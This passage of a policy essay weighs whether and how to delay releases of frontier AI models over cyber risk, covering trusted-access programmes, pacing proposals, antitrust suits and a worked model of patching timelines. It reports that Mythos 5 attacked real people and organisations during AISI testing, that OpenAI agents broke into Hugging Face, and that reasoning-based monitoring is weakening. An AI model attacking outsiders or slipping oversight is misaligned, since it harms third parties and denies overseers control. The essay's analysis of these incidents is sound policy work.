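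A formal licence would at least come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and open to challenge in court.

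### Who gets left out

The dialysis wholesaler could probably manage without trusted access. Its administrator can use an ordinary public model to look for passwords in old scripts, and could apply for Defense Access if the model refused. The administrator mainly lacks time. A company like this benefits more if the gateway's maker has the strongest model and somebody installs the resulting patch.

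Small security firms have more to lose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in an industry where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a nine-week lead over any rival outside the programme. Anthropic may have had good reasons to pick firms with many customers, but that choice also helps the largest firms grow.

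Some help is available for people who can't pay. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The executive order directs American agencies to make security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

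That order has nothing similar for a rural hospital in Bangladesh. Defenders in poorer countries still benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs software they use, but they have less say in what the partner repairs first. A central bank in Dhaka that wanted to test its payment system with Specialized Access would have to accept a review involving the US government. The June order, which covered every foreign national, also showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model in one evening. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats access to frontier models as a question of national sovereignty for this reason. A free Chinese model has weaker safeguards, but no government can switch off a downloaded copy, which may matter more to a hospital that needs it during an attack.

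### Developers judging their own models

In most of these cases, the company that profits from a release also decided that it was safe. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the previous month, and the work may have finished that week. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet.

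Outside testing helped in that case. According to Anthropic, CAISI examined both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But those tests covered misuse by people. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, about as much as Opus 4.8. The following month, Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests, and in later simulations it targeted outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8.

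Anthropic's assessment covered a broad range of behaviour, while AISI's covered difficult security challenges with the cyber filters off. Mythos 5 was the version Anthropic sold for security work with those filters relaxed, so AISI's conditions were closer to the use that mattered most. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also test models before release, if it had enough time. AISI had only a brief period to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and whether it gets longer with future American models may depend on a framework that the US government has not published.

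## Deciding whether to slow deployment

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could still sell the model as soon as it was ready. People who argue about a "slowdown" may mean any of four proposals, and cyber risk is a better reason for some of them than for others.

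| Proposal | What has to wait | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one model's public release | Ordinary customers' access | Vetted defenders' use of the model, and all research |
| Delay an open-weight release | Downloads of the weights | The developer's paid service |
| Slow the use of AI to build stronger AI | A new model's work on its successors | Sales of the new model, and slower research |
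| Pause frontier development | Training of anything more capable | Use of existing models |

Delaying the release of a service or a model's weights changes who can use a model that already exists. Slowing or pausing research instead changes which models will exist later, and doesn't affect the ones attackers already have.

A pause also differs from "pacing", a word that many of the 2026 proposals use. In Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), pacing means choosing how fast AI develops and slowing down when institutions can't keep up. Governments could limit the computing power used for research, require a model to pass safety tests before work continues, or cap how much progress companies make at a time. Leicht points out that someone could oppose strict safety rules and still support pacing, because slower progress gives defenders time to react.

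### The argument from cyber risk

PauseAI's three conditions describe when an AI-assisted attack can happen. An argument for delay also has to compare dates, because waiting achieves little if attackers get the same ability on the same day anyway, and it has to count what the wait costs. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. The model lets people carry out harmful attacks that they couldn't manage or afford before.
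2. Releasing it now would give attackers this ability sooner than they would otherwise get it.
3. Defenders would use the extra time to close a useful share of the openings.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm of making everyone else wait.

Therefore the developer should delay the release.

In this form, the argument supports delaying one model's public release. It also assumes that safeguards on the public version wouldn't stop attackers well enough, since otherwise the developer could release the model with safeguards instead of delaying it. That assumption is easy to defend for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. But the premise about timing fails if an equally good open-weight model is already freely available.

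The case for slowing AI research, as opposed to deployment, depends on new models giving attackers new abilities faster than defenders can fix the vulnerabilities that earlier models exposed. If that is happening, holding back one release won't solve the problem, because the next model will arrive before the fixes are finished.

A pause requires even more justification. Its supporters have to show that slowing down would not be enough, or that some models are dangerous as soon as they exist, perhaps because someone could steal the weights or an agent could attack outsiders during testing. They also need other countries to stop, or the same capabilities will appear elsewhere.

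### What the main proposals rest on

#### PauseAI's four measures

PauseAI would forbid companies from training models that can find zero-days. It would allow developers to release a model or publish its weights only after extensive testing, and not at all if the model had dangerous abilities. It would also require strict security to protect weights from leaks. Companies would have to use their models to find flaws, report them to maintainers and give them enough time to fix the flaws before releasing the models.

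PauseAI prefers a ban on training AI models that can find zero-days, and offers its other measures in case such models are allowed to exist. AI models already find zero-days, so the ban would have to undo progress that companies have made. It also couldn't recall weights that people have downloaded.

The repair measure is more practical, and Project Glasswing carried out much of it voluntarily. But about 1,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in late May, shortly before the company released Fable 5 to the public. PauseAI asks for "sufficient time". If that means waiting until maintainers have fixed everything, clearing the November backlog at the autumn's pace of repair would delay a release by more than three years.

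In *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, PauseAI calls for an international agreement to pause frontier systems until there is a clear consensus that people can build and govern them safely. The pause would exempt narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, and PauseAI isn't asking Britain to stop alone. Its main reason for a pause is that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its operators intend, though it also cites Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's cyber range.

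#### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). Their statement is entirely about cyber risk, but they don't ask anyone to slow down. They tell the leaders of organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with equipment that no longer gets updates, tighten access, rehearse for break-ins and use AI for defence.

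The agencies assume that these models will arrive. Their warning therefore supports the view that defenders are short of time, but not that developers should wait. Someone could cite the same few months as a reason to hold a model back or to give it quickly to every defender who can use it.

#### The July letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the world to be able to slow down if it has to. As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they are not asking any company to slow down now.

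The letter is about AI that automates AI research and so improves faster than people can understand or control. It never mentions cyberattacks, but Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, does in a personal comment, saying that CyberGym and ExploitGym show agents discovering and exploiting real flaws. Nolan also links the letter's timing to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. That incident may have persuaded some people to sign, but the letter does not support delaying a particular release because of hacking.

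Support for such tools had been growing. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the July letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

#### Jakub Pachocki's essay

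Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees cyber risk as partly a reason to go faster. But his *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI monitors this mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

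He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. His first example is cybersecurity, where he sees a "narrow window" for securing critical systems with the best models available. He adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument for slowdowns is based on models that their own developers can't fully control, so it would hold even if nobody ever misused a model to hack.

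#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's case for slowing down relied more on cyber risk in September than in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has started to speed up AI research and because of the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

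That forecast goes far beyond any published test. In those tests, models have taken over one small simulated network at a time. The forecast also concerns agents that misbehave rather than criminals who pay for access to a model. Delaying a public release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

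The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments by companies, mandatory outside testing, independent evaluators who have roughly the access of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Cyberattacks appear in its opening argument as a misuse that good safeguards can prevent. The 60-to-90-day wait is part of the speed limit. In a different part of the plan, Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, which could delay a release for cyber reasons. In June he had already called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

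Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Securing the weights is a cybersecurity measure, but it protects against theft, which can happen whether or not the model is public.

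In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates how much these steps would slow AI development. If the 60 to 90 day wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat low. All the estimates are very uncertain. Lifland considers Amodei's plan a good start but wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal.

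### Objections to delay

#### Defenders and rivals

Defenders need the models too, as Pachocki's argument implies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Washington's June order led Anthropic to freeze nearly all access to Mythos and Fable, so defenders lost the models along with other users.

Delaying a model's release can also keep it from defenders. The usual reply is to give defenders access before the public release. This helps large software makers, who tend to get access first, but not small firms that have to wait with the public. Under a pause, defenders would keep the models they already have and lose only the next one, which matters little if attackers can't get it either. If only some countries pause, attackers may get a model that defenders lack.

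Another objection is that rivals and open models will catch up anyway, but a delay of a few months still reduces the danger if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. In June, CyberScoop put open models six to eight months behind the frontier, and AISI's later tests put the lag at four to seven months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had also come closer to the frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected.

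Slowing American companies may also slow Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying, which the public evidence doesn't settle. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to concerns about China by saying that there are other ways to slow it down and that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions.

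Competition among American companies is a more immediate threat to a delay. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company's delay could lose much of its effect as soon as a competitor launches. A competitor with a closed model has safeguards and can ban users, so attackers may gain less from the launch than the model's test scores suggest.

#### Who gets to decide

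Any restriction leaves the strongest tools with the developer, its chosen partners and perhaps a government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. A leading company stands to gain from rules that make it harder to overtake.

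PauseAI replies that unrestricted development concentrates power too. It cites Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, who acknowledged that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing resources. The argument is fair for closed models, because a company still controls its model when it sells access to millions of customers. It is much less convincing for open-weight models, because no company or government can switch off a model once people have downloaded it. Delaying open-weight releases does take some power away from users.

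Better rules would address more of Karpf's objection than trusting either side's motives would. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, so that officials can't do it secretly or arbitrarily. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should generally be free to pass stronger laws than Congress, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A delay that ends on a fixed date unless someone publishes a reason to extend it would give the people in charge less room to favour themselves.

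#### Foreseeable progress and slow institutions

If progress was foreseeable, defenders have already had years to prepare, and it isn't obvious why another 90 days would help. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes an essay in which Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. According to CyberScoop, the advice from intelligence agencies has largely stayed the same for decades.

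However, people can foresee that models will improve without knowing which line of code has a flaw. OpenBSD's maintainers could have predicted Mythos Preview perfectly and still not known about the 27-year-old flaw it found. The objection is right about default passwords and abandoned equipment, because owners who have ignored decades of warnings are unlikely to act on one more unless somebody makes them.

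Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast models improve. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. On this view, people who concentrate on slowing AI are neglecting the work that would protect them from models that will be available anyway.

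The researchers accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. In cybersecurity, the slowness of the institutions they describe is another reason to want that time, as long as the institutions use it. If a hospital doesn't start replacing its old systems during the delay, the attack is only postponed.

#### Competition law

Companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but competitors can't freely make agreements that leave customers with a worse product. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, alleging that they had made an illegal deal. Huamani (2026) describes the complaint in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. It also cites the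 July letter, whose signatories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one. Both remarks are now part of the case. The complaint is only an allegation, and three executives praising a rival's essay falls short of a signed agreement, but a cautious company lawyer would probably still advise against the next joint announcement.

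Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to one developer delaying one model, or to a delay that the law requires. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that a company can take at least a small step alone.

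### What 90 days buys for three products

Suppose a developer has a new model that finds and exploits software flaws much better than any other model. The developer can release it to the public now, or give it to software makers now and to the public in 90 days. For simplicity, assume that attackers can get past the public version's safeguards and that no comparable model appears during those 90 days. The model finds 60 serious flaws in each of three products.

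- A browser has a paid team that fixes two flaws a day. Each fix reaches users ten days later through automatic updates.
- Volunteers run a software library and fix one flaw every five days. Products that use the library take another 30 days to include each fix.
- A factory controller never gets patches. The factory will replace it in ten years.

One flaw that stays open for one day after attackers have the model counts as one flaw-day.

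| | Browser | Library | Factory controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws still open on day 90 | 0 | 48 | 60 |
| Flaw-days if the public gets the model now | 1,500 | 10,800 | 219,000 |
| Flaw-days if the public waits 90 days | 0 | 5,760 | 213,600 |
| Reduction | 100% | 47% | 2.5% |

By day 90, when attackers get the model, users have received only the 12 fixes that volunteers finished by day 60, so 48 of the library's flaws are still open. That number then falls steadily to zero on day 330, which gives 48 × 240 / 2 = 5,760 flaw-days.

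For the browser, the 90-day delay removes the whole danger, but 40 days would have been enough, so the public waits 50 days longer than necessary.

The library's 47% is misleading because an attacker needs only one way in. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using any given flaw, the chance of succeeding with at least one is 95% when 60 are open and 91% when 48 are. After three months of work by the volunteers, the library is almost as easy to break into on release day as it was at the start. Helping them would do more than giving them more time. If a paid team wrote fixes at the browser's rate, all 60 fixes would reach users by day 60, even with the 30-day wait for other products to include them.

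A 90-day delay gives the factory's controller three months out of ten years without attacks that depend on the new model. This helps only if the owner uses the time to protect the controller in some way other than patching. The Five Eyes agencies advise isolating systems that don't need outside connections. If the factory takes the controller off the internet on day 60, the delay prevents every remote attack that depends on the new model, whereas an immediate release would have left the controller exposed for two months.

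### When delay helps, does nothing or harms

The same reasoning works for any single flaw. Count the days from when the model is ready:

- D is the day the public gets the model.
- L is the day attackers get an equal ability some other way, from a rival, an open-weight model or a thief.
- S is the day the people responsible for the software get the model.
- R is the number of days they then need to write the fix and get it installed.

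Attackers start on whichever comes first, D or L. Call that day A. If everyone gets the model on day 0, the flaw is exposed for R days. With a delay, it is exposed from day A until day S + R. The difference is:

days of exposure avoided = min(R, A − S)

Delay helps when A − S is positive, meaning defenders get the model before attackers get anything as good. If defenders have it 90 days earlier and need 40 days to make a repair, the delay avoids all 40 days of exposure. If they need 200 days, it avoids 90 of them.

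Delaying deployment gives defenders no advantage when it sets them back as much as it does attackers. If a developer withholds a model from everyone for 90 days, both sides start three months later and the same flaws still need fixing. Delay also has no net effect if attackers already have the ability and defenders lose nothing by waiting. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique behind the June withdrawal was such a case, because older and cheaper models could already do the same thing.

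Delay does harm when A − S is negative. Suppose the developer withholds the model from everyone until day 90, but an equally good open-weight model appears on day 60. Attackers start on day 60 and the browser's team starts on day 90, so each of the 60 flaws is exposed for 30 days longer than if the developer had released the model at once. That adds 1,800 flaw-days to the original 1,500. The team could avoid the added exposure by switching to the open-weight model on day 60, if it were ready.

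Who gets early access matters at least as much as how long the delay lasts, because S differs between organizations. A browser maker with early access has an S of zero, while a small software firm without it has to wait until day D. The same 90-day delay can therefore protect the browser without helping the small firm, and can even leave the firm worse off if an open-weight model arrives early.

Cybersecurity alone doesn't justify a delay beyond L, the day attackers will have the ability anyway. Before then, each extra day tends to help less than the last as defenders close more of the flaws, while the public continues to go without the model's benefits. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to calculate the best release date. A developer could watch how many serious flaws defenders fix each week, and release the model when repairs stall or a comparable model appears.

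#### Applying the test to the other proposals

Delaying the release of open weights helps defenders more than attackers if the developer already sells the model as a service. Nearly every defender, including small firms, can start using the model immediately, while attackers have to deal with the developer's filters and bans. The benefit lasts until someone else publishes equally good weights. That could take months if the developer leads in open weights, but if it is catching up, equally good weights may already be available.

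Slowing AI research gives defenders more time to fix flaws between models, but it doesn't by itself put them ahead, because it affects both sides' access to the next model. If each new model exposes F flaws and maintainers fix r a day, the backlog grows unless models arrive at least F / r days apart. For the library, that is 60 / 0.2 = 300 days. OpenAI released major new models in July, September and November 2026. If a model that exposed another 60 flaws arrived every 60 days, the library's volunteers would fix 12 each time and fall 48 further behind.

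This is the best cybersecurity argument for pacing, and Leicht makes a version of it when he describes defenders still "reeling from Mythos" as an open-source equivalent comes out. But to close the gap between 60 days and 300, pacing would have to stretch every interval fivefold. Amodei's waiting period is unlikely to do that, since Lifland's estimates suggest it would delay major milestones by a few months in total. Raising r from 0.2 to 1 would close the same gap without slowing any research, though someone would have to find and pay the extra maintainers.

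A pause would stop new models from adding to the backlog, but attackers would still have the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and everything else they have downloaded. Open-weight models from any country the pause didn't cover could also keep catching up with GPT-6.2 Astra. A pause would therefore protect mainly against abilities that no model has yet. To justify a pause by cyber risk alone, supporters would have to show that those abilities would do damage that early access, better safeguards and faster repair couldn't prevent.
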